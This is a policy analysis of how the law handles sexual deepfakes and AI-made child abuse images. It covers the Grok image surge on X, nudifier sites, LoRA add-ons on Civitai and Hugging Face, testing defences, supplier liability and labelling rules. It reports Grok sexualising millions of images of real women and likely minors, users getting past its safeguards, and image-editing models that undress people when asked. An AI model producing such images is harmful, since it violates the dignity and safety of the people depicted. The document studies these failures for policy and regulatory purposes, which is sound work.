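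A third approach measures what an add-on file enables the base model to do. If the base model cannot make abuse images without the file, the file appears responsible for them. This test works less well for the actress's file, because the file adds a face and the base model supplies the nudity. Neither is a nudifier by itself, and researchers do not yet have an accepted way to divide responsibility between them.

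Prosecutors might try to avoid the problem by treating the model as a collection of illegal images. British and American guidance already treats data that can be converted into an image, such as a compressed file, as equivalent to the image. But a compressed file always unpacks into the same picture, whereas a model mostly produces new ones. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to get a model to reproduce 350,000 of the most-duplicated pictures in its training data and recovered only 109 near-copies. Unless a model has memorised abuse images, an ordinary possession offence fits it poorly, which is one reason to have a separate offence for tools.

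Intent tests work best against people who sell or promote a tool, because selling it requires telling customers what it does. The tests are least effective against someone who quietly builds a tool for personal use.

### When testing is a crime

Developers face a different problem of proof when they test whether their safeguards work. The direct way to check whether a model will produce AI CSAM is to ask it to, but if the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image. Good intentions do not automatically excuse that in England and Wales. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025, a speaker introducing the government's solution acknowledged that testers could face prosecution for images they created during testing (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)).

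The perverse result is that the companies most anxious to obey the law have the most reason to avoid testing. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2025) argued for the government that the law should change because, without testing, developers cannot tell when safeguards fail or check that a repair has worked.

Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act addresses this with a "technology testing defence". A minister can make regulations that authorise particular people or organisations to test AI systems under set conditions. An authorised tester who makes an illegal image during that work has a defence to the offences listed in the regulations. The government first planned the defence only for child sexual abuse images. Hanson's amendments extended it to other material that facilitates child abuse, such as advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and intimate images of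 adults.

Limiting the defence to authorised testers makes it harder for an offender to pass off a private collection as research. But it also leaves independent researchers and small companies unprotected until a minister approves them. The tool offences have defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and Ofcom's online safety work, but none for a company checking its own product. The authorisation scheme is not yet running, so developers are expected to prevent these images but have no legally safe way to check whether they have.

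The United States has no comparable exemption. The EU's ban on AI CSAM systems allows testing to check compliance, but only where national law already gives the tester a defence. The same company test could therefore be legal in one member state and a crime in another.

Until such schemes exist, testers have to use substitutes, as Mantzarlis did with the picture of an invented adult. A substitute can show that a nudifier undresses whatever it receives, but not whether a more careful service would recognise and protect a real person. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see in full how nudifiers process uploaded photos, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with real images that people have donated for the purpose. Children cannot consent to donate their pictures, so tests for AI CSAM will still need something like the British defence.

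## How far can a general-purpose AI provider be held responsible?

The provider of a general-purpose tool has a better defence than the owner of a nudifier, who can hardly deny knowing what customers want. Most uses of a general-purpose tool are lawful, and somebody else asked for each harmful image. That defence is weakest for Grok, the chatbot used to undress women in images on X, because one company made the image model, ran the chatbot and owned the social network where the pictures appeared. That company, xAI, now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and is called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

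### Counting the images

Users were already asking Grok to undress women in late December 2025, but the requests multiplied after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture the chatbot had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder to count the images Grok's account posted on X. The account posted 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

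Many of those images were harmless. The New York Times reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and then checked some by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online hate and disinformation, classed 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised, a count that included men and children. According to The Decoder, the centre extrapolated this to about 3 million sexualised images out of 4.6 million.

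Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 suggestive or nudifying images an hour over a single day. Averaged over their own periods, the newspaper's estimate is about 8,300 an hour and the centre's about 11,400, so the three different methods agree reasonably well. Musk sued the centre in 2023 over its research on hate speech, but the two lower figures do not depend on its work.

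The centre's figures include images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not the person existed or had agreed to the picture, so none of them is a count of sexual deepfakes. Its figure for children needs the same caution. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives it as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the centre extrapolated it from 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and a picture of a child in a bikini may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

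The definition also matters to Musk's denial. In January Musk wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images generated by Grok", Sherwood News reported. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Grok typically refused to produce nudity but agreed to put people in revealing clothes. Musk's statement and the centre's count could therefore both be true.

TechSpot compares Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour for Grok with an average of 79 on the other leading sites combined. These counts cover public posts, but nudifiers normally deliver images privately to the customer, so the comparison does not show that Grok made nearly all the world's nudified images that week.

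### Two restrictions and no second count

X restricted Grok twice in January. It first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, on 9 January by most accounts or 8 January according to Conger and colleagues. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted the same day that the stand-alone Grok app stayed free. The following week X said that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

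These two changes should be the best available test of what a provider can achieve by changing its own product. Conger and colleagues say the first change reduced the number of images significantly, but they give no figure for the days that followed, and nobody else appears to have published one for either change. Repeating the count with the same data supplier and the same two models would have been fairly easy. Even a large fall would have needed careful interpretation, because a craze that began with one celebrity's post may have been about to fade anyway.

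The available evidence on Grok's safeguards is a set of spot checks. After the second restriction, the reporters found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In October, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) relayed Reuters findings that Grok would still sexualise people even when the user said those people had not consented. Investigators for the state of Virginia got inconsistent results in November, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). These checks show that the safeguards sometimes fail, but without a failure rate, nobody can say whether they stop half of such requests or nearly all.

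The paywall was an odd remedy. It probably deterred casual users, and subscribers leave payment details that police can trace. But the company earned money from anyone who carried on, and as Popular AI points out, the paywall changed who could ask for an edit without changing which edits the tool would make.

X also had trouble removing what its own chatbot had posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that some images remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts were deleted. All of these images came from a single account run by the company, whereas most platforms have to search for abuse among the posts of millions of users.

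It is unknown whether users moved to other tools. The app and website were the obvious places to go, since on 22 January they still let people make sexual content in private. Ding and colleagues cite reports that people had also used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women down to bikinis, and that Telegram groups had formed around making such images with Grok. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's traffic figure for nudifiers is an average over the four months from December to March, so it would not show a jump in January. People who joined in because others were doing it, and because the button was free and in front of them, may be less likely to seek out a specialist site than people with settled habits. This is a guess that monthly traffic data could test.

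### Which pressure came first

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | The surge begins |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X |
| 8–9 January | X limits Grok's images to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| Week of 12 January | X announces a block on images of real people in revealing clothing |
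| 23 January | 35 US attorneys general write to xAI |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 16 March | Three plaintiffs file a class action in California |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue |

X made both changes within about two and a half weeks of the start of the surge, while Ofcom and the European Commission have yet to decide their cases. X made the first change before either regulator had opened an investigation and before Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Those blocks may have contributed to the second change, but X faced other pressure at almost the same time. Several governments threatened to suspend X and Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries a report that X went beyond the paywall under pressure from European regulators.

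Apple, too, threatened to remove the Grok app from its store. An app store can act without a court order, and removal would have been a serious loss, since the app ranked fifth among Apple's free apps when California opened its own investigation in January. Yet the company first restricted the chatbot's public account on X, where everybody could see its output, and left the app unrestricted.

Commercial threats and publicity were fast, but the legal cases were not useless. A regulator's letter differs from bad publicity because the regulator can impose heavy fines and ask a court to block a site.

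### The cases in December 2026

Ofcom's investigation is the furthest advanced but still has no findings. Ofcom is examining whether X did enough to assess and reduce the risk of such images spreading, and to take them down. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok in February, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), explains that on 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom had also noticed that unverified accounts could see some age-restricted pornography. X fixed this immediately once Ofcom raised it, again without a penalty, though the fault had little to do with Grok.

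Ofcom thinks its emergency powers are too slow. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained that an interim court order takes about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting the regulator order a company to act provisionally in urgent cases. Such a power would have mattered more than a larger fine in an episode in which more than 4 million images appeared in nine days. It would also let an official restrict a service before proving a breach, so it would need a short time limit and a quick appeal.

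The European case is about risk assessment. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. The question in the European Commission's investigation is whether X did this properly when it built Grok into the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X was not allowed to leave it out. If the Commission agrees, it could establish a breach without attributing any image to anyone. The case was still open on 3 December.

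American states began by sending letters, including a cease-and-desist letter in which California's attorney general gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The joint letter of 23 January had 35 signatories (Wisconsin Department of Justice, 2026). They asked the company to make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. The last measure would help a woman who posted the photo herself, but not one whose former partner uploads it.

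Virginia and Oregon then became the first states to sue SpaceX over Grok, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both lawsuits rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled people about their safeguards. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, so the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. As a hypothetical example, if a court found ten misleading statements, Oregon's maximum would be $250,000, a negligible sum for SpaceX. If the court counted each statement once for each of 100,000 users, the maximum would be $25 billion.

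Suing over broken promises is practical, because the state need not settle whether the user or the chatbot made the image, but it is also limited. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* presents the case as being about account holders whom the company misled, but the women in the pictures may have no account. A company could also avoid such a claim by promising nothing. Oregon goes further and argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, which comes closest to the central question of whether a provider owes the public a reasonably safe tool.

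Two of the three plaintiffs in the Californian *Class Action Complaint* (2026) are minors. Their lawyers allege that xAI knowingly designed, marketed and profited from the image generator, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026). A private suit like this can compensate the people in the pictures. Virginia is also seeking restitution, but for consumers the companies allegedly misled.

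### A picture made in private

The episode exposed a gap in British law. The Online Safety Act was written mainly for search engines and services where users see each other's content. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls outside the act if people interact only with the chatbot, it does not search the web, and it cannot generate pornography.

If a man used a thread on X to ask Grok for a nude image of a former colleague, other users could see the result, and X had legal duties about it. If he made the same request in the stand-alone Grok app and kept the picture to himself, those duties did not apply. At most, the provider had to check that he was an adult, which does not protect the colleague. Until 6 February, he was not committing an offence by creating the image either. Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images made with the stand-alone service because the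 Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots.

Data protection law was less restricted. On 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, opened an investigation into xAI as well as X. It concerns whether they processed people's data lawfully and whether Grok had proper safeguards, so it does not depend on anyone sharing the picture.

On 16 February the government announced that it would close the gap by amending the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. The law firm Lewis Silkin says the plan would require chatbot providers outside the Online Safety Act to protect their users from illegal content. This duty would remove the distinction between the thread and the app, but only for future conduct, and Ofcom's case against X still rests on the older duties. The Crime and Policing Act's new tool offences are a poor substitute because they depend on what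 a reasonable person would think a tool was for, and few people would think a chatbot was meant for a prohibited use. The EU's ban is better suited because it also covers general-purpose systems with inadequate safeguards.

### The user's fault or the provider's?

X maintained from the start that users were responsible. In early January its safety team warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In November, replying to the state lawsuits, the team said that people had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and that it had since tightened them and was working with the police.

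The argument for holding the user responsible has some merit. The user picks the photo, knows whether the woman in it agreed, and often means to humiliate her. We don't usually blame camera makers for what voyeurs do with their cameras. If courts held providers liable for every image a determined user managed to get from their systems, the safest course for providers would be to refuse any request involving the human body, including requests for pictures for swimwear shops and medical students.

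Unlike a camera maker, Grok's provider receives each request and produces the image itself. Users typed their requests in public, in plain words, and the company's own account posted the results. For most of the surge, they did not need to evade safeguards, because Grok put real people in bikinis when asked, and X announced a general block only in the week of 12 January. Deliberate evasion may explain some of the worst images, but it is a poor explanation for a total of 1.8 million.

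The company also chose how much to spend on prevention. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Virginia's complaint, quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), alleges that executives removed standard safeguards to win users, so that weak protection was "not a failure but a feature". That is an allegation, and a small team does not prove intent. Still, the company's incentives favoured inaction. On 6 January X's head of product reported the highest engagement in the site's history, without mentioning the pictures. The case clearly meets Kraakman's second condition for gatekeeper liability, that the gatekeeper lacks sufficient reasons of its own to act.

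The best argument for targeting the provider is that it can change how its system responds to every user at once. South Korean police recorded 1,827 deepfake offences in a year, with a special crackdown under way. Grok was posting more than three times that many suggestive images every hour. Most would not have been crimes under South Korean law, but no police force could have sorted through them, let alone traced the people who requested them. In January, the company changed how Grok responded to all such requests, though imperfectly.

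The law can hold both providers and users responsible. A sensible division would make the provider responsible for what its tool produces in response to plain, foreseeable requests, and for how quickly it acts once it knows of abuse. Users would be responsible for requesting harmful outputs. When someone works hard to defeat a reasonable safeguard, most of the blame shifts to that person, but a provider that has seen the same method succeed for months can no longer claim that the abuse was unforeseeable.

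### If separate firms had done the work

Few providers are as exposed as xAI was, because it trained the image model, ran the chatbot and owned the social network. If three separate firms had filled these roles, the network's owner would have seen the finished picture but perhaps not the request. The chatbot firm would have seen both the request and the original photo, so it would be the natural firm to hold to a duty to refuse. The model's developer could have checked requests only if they passed through its own servers.

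The case for holding a provider responsible depends more on what the provider can see and change than on whether it built the model. The case is strong for any company that processes requests itself, even if it rents the model from another company. It largely disappears for a developer whose model runs on someone else's computer, because the developer cannot refuse requests or change settings there.

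## What can be done about open models and the firms that keep abusive tools running?

Developers of open-weight models can clean the training data before release. They can also ask people to leave contact details and accept a set of rules before downloading the trained parameters. Mai and colleagues point out that this registration records who took the model but does not control what they do with it.

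After releasing an open model, a developer has only indirect signs of how people use it, such as download counts and altered versions on hosting sites. Some developers build an invisible watermark into every picture the model generates. If police find a watermarked image on a seized laptop, the watermark could help them show that the owner made the image rather than downloaded it. Studies disagree on whether watermarks survive when somebody retrains the model.

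Someone who runs a model at home pays nobody and leaves no record on a company's server. The law can still target the websites that host model files and the infrastructure suppliers that nudifiers depend on.

### What an add-on file does

Most of the add-on files that teach a model one person's face use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adjusts the model without rewriting it. An image model consists largely of big grids of numbers. Call one of them *W*. Training an add-on leaves *W* alone and produces two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*. When the model runs, the software multiplies them together and adds the result:

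*W′ = W + B × A*

For example, a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 holds 16 million numbers. If *B* is 4,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,000, the add-on needs only 64,000 numbers, 0.4 percent as many. People can therefore train an add-on on a good home computer and share it separately from the model. Many add-ons imitate a painter's style or a cartoon character.

### Counting the files

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted publicly downloadable models of real people, using names, tags and descriptions without generating any images. They first collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. These 34,439 models, mostly LoRA add-ons, had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022.

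The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 widely used versions of two families of open-weight models, taken from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a much larger site for AI models of every kind. About 2,080 reproduced a real person, and 96 percent of those people were women. Fewer than 200 of the files were on Hugging Face.

These counts end in December 2024 and cover tools for copying a person's likeness, some of which may never have produced a sexual image. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2 percent "nude", but they had a reason to avoid explicit tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Some of the "celebrities" were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

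The total itself seems sound. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) used Civitai's own flag for real people instead of the uploaders' tags and found 33,804 add-ons, about 15 percent of all those on the site.

### What followed Civitai's ban

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. The company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. That total is well above the earlier counts, partly because people had been uploading almost 2,400 a month by the end of 2024.

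Civitai had announced a short delay before the deletions, and users copied files during it. By July, more than 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face under generic names. Wagner and Cetinic conclude that harmful files can "migrate rather than disappear". On these figures, about nine in ten of the banned models had not resurfaced on Hugging Face, but that probably overstates what the ban achieved. People are most likely to save the most popular files, may have moved others to private channels, and can still use any they had already downloaded.

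The ban made things harder for newcomers, who could no longer find a model of an actress by searching for her name on a large public site. It made little difference to a man who wanted a fake nude of a former colleague, because nobody had uploaded a model of her. He already had to train his own or use a nudifier. Nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer sexual deepfakes after the ban. Posting rose over the same months on the three sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed, so any effect was too small to show there.

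Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people in the company's content policy, but Hawkins and colleagues had read the policy as banning them unless the person consented. When a journalist later sent the company links to such models, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

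### When the host also runs the model

Hugging Face stores model files and also hosts "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model without installing anything. The model runs on machines that Hugging Face provides, so the usual excuse for open-weight models, that nobody can see how people use them, is much weaker here.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3 percent of these Spaces checked what they produced, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. They then asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress the person in an AI-made picture, and seven did.

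Finally, they set up their own editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests, 73 percent of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent were to undress or sexualise the person in an uploaded picture, and 6.7 percent, or about 50, involved a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. That is doubtful, since people refused by other services may try every new editing page they find, and users who get an error message may reword their request and resubmit it. The researchers also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Still, even half the reported share would be high for pages that looked like ordinary photo editors.

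On 30 July 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about these findings. According to her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, the company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make such images. If it works well, Hugging Face could focus on a short list of risky Spaces without inspecting every request.

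Australia has gone furthest in placing a legal duty on a model host. After warnings from the country's regulator, eSafety, Hugging Face changed its terms in late 2025. Everyone who uploads a model must now take steps to stop people using it to make child abuse or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, it risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The new terms do not cover sexual deepfakes of adults. Months after the change, Bouchaud and Semenzin found no Space that checked users' requests, so it evidently did not make developers add filters.

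### Hosting and sign-in

Most people who want a sexual deepfake do not need to handle model files, because nudifier sites will make the deepfake for them. These sites need other firms to keep them online and bring them customers. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 nudifier sites in 2025 for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed 181 in 2026.

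| Service | Supplier | 85 sites, 2025 | 181 sites, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting or content delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare | 62 | Not counted together |
| Content delivery and protection from attacks | Cloudflare | Not counted separately | 104 |
| Hosting | Vercel | Not reported | 28 |
| Sign-in | Google | 53 | Not reported |
| Managing visitor-tracking code | Google | Not reported | 93 |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | Not reported | 65 |

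The institute stresses that nothing suggests these suppliers know what the sites do. Many of the services are automated, so a customer can sign up without speaking to anyone.

Losing a supplier can force a site to close. MrDeepfakes blamed its closure on a service provider's withdrawal and the loss of its data. Nudifiers may be more resilient because, the institute found, their owners use modern software that lets them switch suppliers quickly. Among 28 sites it examined closely, the institute also found at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator, so a supplier that drops one address may still be serving the same operator at another.

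Google sign-in matters less to a site's survival. Without it, visitors would have to create a password, which might deter people who are only curious. Losing the familiar button might also deter people who take it as a sign that the site is respectable. Google could withdraw the service from known nudifiers with almost no harm to anyone else, yet six of the ten leading sites still offered it in late 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

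### Search and advertising

About a quarter of visits to the ten busiest nudifiers come from unpaid search results, so search engines could directly cut visits by roughly that share at most if they removed every link.

Ding and colleagues report that the state attorneys general, in their 2025 letter to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, complained that searches for undressing apps returned direct links to the apps and ranked lists of the best ones, without any warning. When the institute tried similar searches for its 2026 study, all three search engines still returned links to nudifiers on the first page. Some were in articles on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. The institute also asked six AI chatbots for a list of nudifiers, and all six refused, so refusing such requests is at least technically feasible.

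Advertising brings in fewer people directly. Display ads accounted for 2.7 percent of visits to the ten busiest sites, though someone who first sees a site in an ad may later return by typing its address. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 ads on Meta's platforms since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of them, but an ad has usually reached people by the time it comes down. At least 5,909 of the ads, just over half, promoted websites or came from advertisers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. The company could have stopped those without better detection by checking ads against the names it had already received.

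### App stores

In January 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos or put them in very little clothing. The apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue worldwide, and the stores take a share of that revenue. These totals cover people who downloaded the apps for any purpose, so they do not measure how many used them to undress someone.

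Apple's and Google's app stores removed most of the nudify apps, but such apps later returned. In April, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) said that the stores' own search suggestions and ads sometimes led users to them. Age ratings made 31 of the apps available to minors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found nudifiers in both stores in March, but none when it repeated the searches in June.

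The stores can therefore remove apps that describe themselves as nudifiers, at least for a time, but apps with innocent descriptions are harder to find by keyword. The 155 face-swap services mentioned earlier, which researchers asked for nudes, came from these two stores, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). One app that complied was advertised as a way to make friends laugh. To catch such apps, the stores would have to test them, which raises the legal problems described earlier.

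### Payments

The attorneys general noted in their letter to payment companies that sellers of sexual deepfakes and nudifiers displayed some of those companies' logos. But a logo is weak evidence that a site can take the card. The institute found Visa's name or logo on 19 of the 181 sites and Mastercard's on 14, but did not check whether payments worked. When it followed the payment process on 28 sites, it found card options that passed through a cryptocurrency firm, which makes it harder for a card company to see who the seller is. At least four sites accepted a messaging app's currency, which customers can buy through Apple's or Google's app store. Apple and Google may therefore be helping nudifiers collect income, even though both ban them from their stores.

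Pressure from payment firms worked on Civitai because it was a company with investors and lawful customers, and it needed ordinary card payments. A nudifier's owner has less to protect and can fall back on cryptocurrency, though some customers won't bother to use it. Cutting off payments doesn't stop people from using free trials or running models on their own computers.

### What suppliers have to do by law

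Most of this pressure has come from journalists and from letters sent by officials. The attorneys general were making requests that the companies could decline. Ding and colleagues classed five American state laws as targeting technology companies, but none of them is aimed at web hosts, search engines, app stores or payment firms.

The institute points out that Britain's Online Safety Act places duties on search engines but covers app stores only in part. The act affects most other suppliers mainly when a site defies Ofcom, which can then ask a court to order firms such as payment and advertising services to stop dealing with that site. The EU's Digital Services Act let the European Commission question Apple, Google and Meta when the nudifier ban took effect, but the Commission did not announce similar requests to payment firms or web hosts.

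### Should suppliers be liable?

The argument for making suppliers liable is that they are few and can act quickly. Cloudflare serves 104 of the institute's 181 sites, and closing a site's account is much faster than tracing its owner through Belize. Suppliers also have a business to lose, so the threat of a fine is credible.

How much good this would do depends on displacement, the share of the dropped sites' use that would move to other sites or return when the same sites found a new supplier. Suppose Cloudflare dropped all 104 sites, and their share of total use matched their share of the list. Total use would fall by 17 percent if displacement were 70 percent, and by 3 percent if it were 95 percent.

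Suppliers can also block too much. Civitai once used a computing firm, OctoML, to generate images for its users. After 404 Media reported that some of the output could count as child abuse material, OctoML added a filter that also rejected a plain request for a nude woman, according to the outlet's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Such a request need not involve a real person. The ban on models of real people also covered two models of Vladimir Putin, which someone might have wanted for satire.

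A private company also decides these cases by its own standards. Hugging Face removed models that made China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing but kept similar ones of President Biden, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found. A court would have to give reasons for treating the two differently. A customer dropped by a payment firm or web host may have no appeal, and may lose its whole business instead of a single file.

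General liability would encourage suppliers to drop any customer with adult content, including people who sell pictures of themselves. A narrower duty would avoid much of this. A regulator could publish a list of services it has found to be nudifiers without adequate consent checks, and require suppliers to stop serving them within a few days. Listed services should have access to a quick appeal. Suppliers would not have to judge what every customer does, and the regulator could notify all suppliers at once, leaving a listed site with fewer places to go. Pirates similarly had fewer places to go when Britain blocked many sites at once. Judging by Meta's repeat advertisers, a list would probably help only if suppliers were penalized for ignoring it.

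### Could a model count as an illegal image?

None of this affects a model file already on somebody's computer. British and American guidance already treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image itself, so the law could apply directly to the file if the model's parameters counted as such data.

If a model's parameters counted as illegal images, anyone who kept the model could be guilty of possession, and a site that hosted it might have to remove it as it would a photograph. Whether they count is an open question. The comparison with a compressed file is imperfect because unpacking the file always produces the same picture, while a model mostly makes new ones.

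The comparison is closer when a model has memorised a picture well enough for someone to recover it. The experiment with 350,000 training pictures, mentioned earlier, suggests that this is rare in large models, and pictures that appear only once should be even harder to recover. Small add-ons are more likely to memorise pictures, but researchers have studied them less. A court might also consider how easy recovery is, since a model's owner hardly possesses, in the ordinary sense, a picture that only a specialist can extract after weeks of work.

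If a trace of one child abuse image from old training data were enough to make possessing a model illegal, many people who use widely downloaded models for landscapes or advertising could become criminals. Requiring prosecutors to recover an actual illegal image from the model file would avoid this result.

Platforms can find copies of a picture by hashing, but Mai and colleagues know of no equivalent for models. If a woman complains about an add-on file with her name on it, the obvious way for a host to check is to run the file and compare the result with her photo, which could create the image she fears. Researchers have had some success recovering a likeness from an add-on's numbers alone, and a host might one day use this method to check a complaint without generating a picture of her.

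## What changes when the viewer is the one deceived?

A man who orders a fake nude of a former colleague knows it is fake, but a voter watching an AI-made video of a candidate may not. A father who gets a call in his daughter's cloned voice asking for money may also be fooled. Punishing them for watching or listening makes no sense, because a threat cannot deter people from something they do not know they are doing. It would also discourage fraud victims from going to the police. Many people who forward a political fake believe it too, so a threat would not deter them either. The law can instead try to protect viewers by telling them what they are looking at or by paying back what they lose.

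### Whom the labelling rules bind

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, about six months after four government agencies issued them (Mok, 2025, *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*). AI-made content needs a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*). Platforms must check for these labels. If a platform finds the hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If it finds no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-made, it tells viewers that the content may be AI-made. If only the platform's own software detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-made.

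Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI tools to mark what their systems generate so that software can recognise it. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, which under the Act include any realistic fake of a person, place or event. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, with some exceptions. These duties began on 2 August 2026, and content already in circulation does not need a mark, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt.

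The 2026 amendments gave tools already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* describes this as the only extension under Article 50. The extension does not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

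India's government published its amended IT rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The rules cover services that help people create or spread synthetic content (DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026)). Large platforms must ask users whether a post is AI-made, check the answer by technical means and label the post if it is AI-made (Chambers' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*). DW reports that the labels must be permanent.

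| | China | EU, Article 50 | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older tools | 20 February 2026 |
| Tool providers | Visible and hidden labels | Machine-readable marks | Labels and permanent metadata |
| Platforms | Check and label | No labelling duty in this article | Large ones ask users, check and label |
| People who post | Declare AI content; no tampering with labels | Disclose deepfakes, unless the use is personal | Answer the platform's question |

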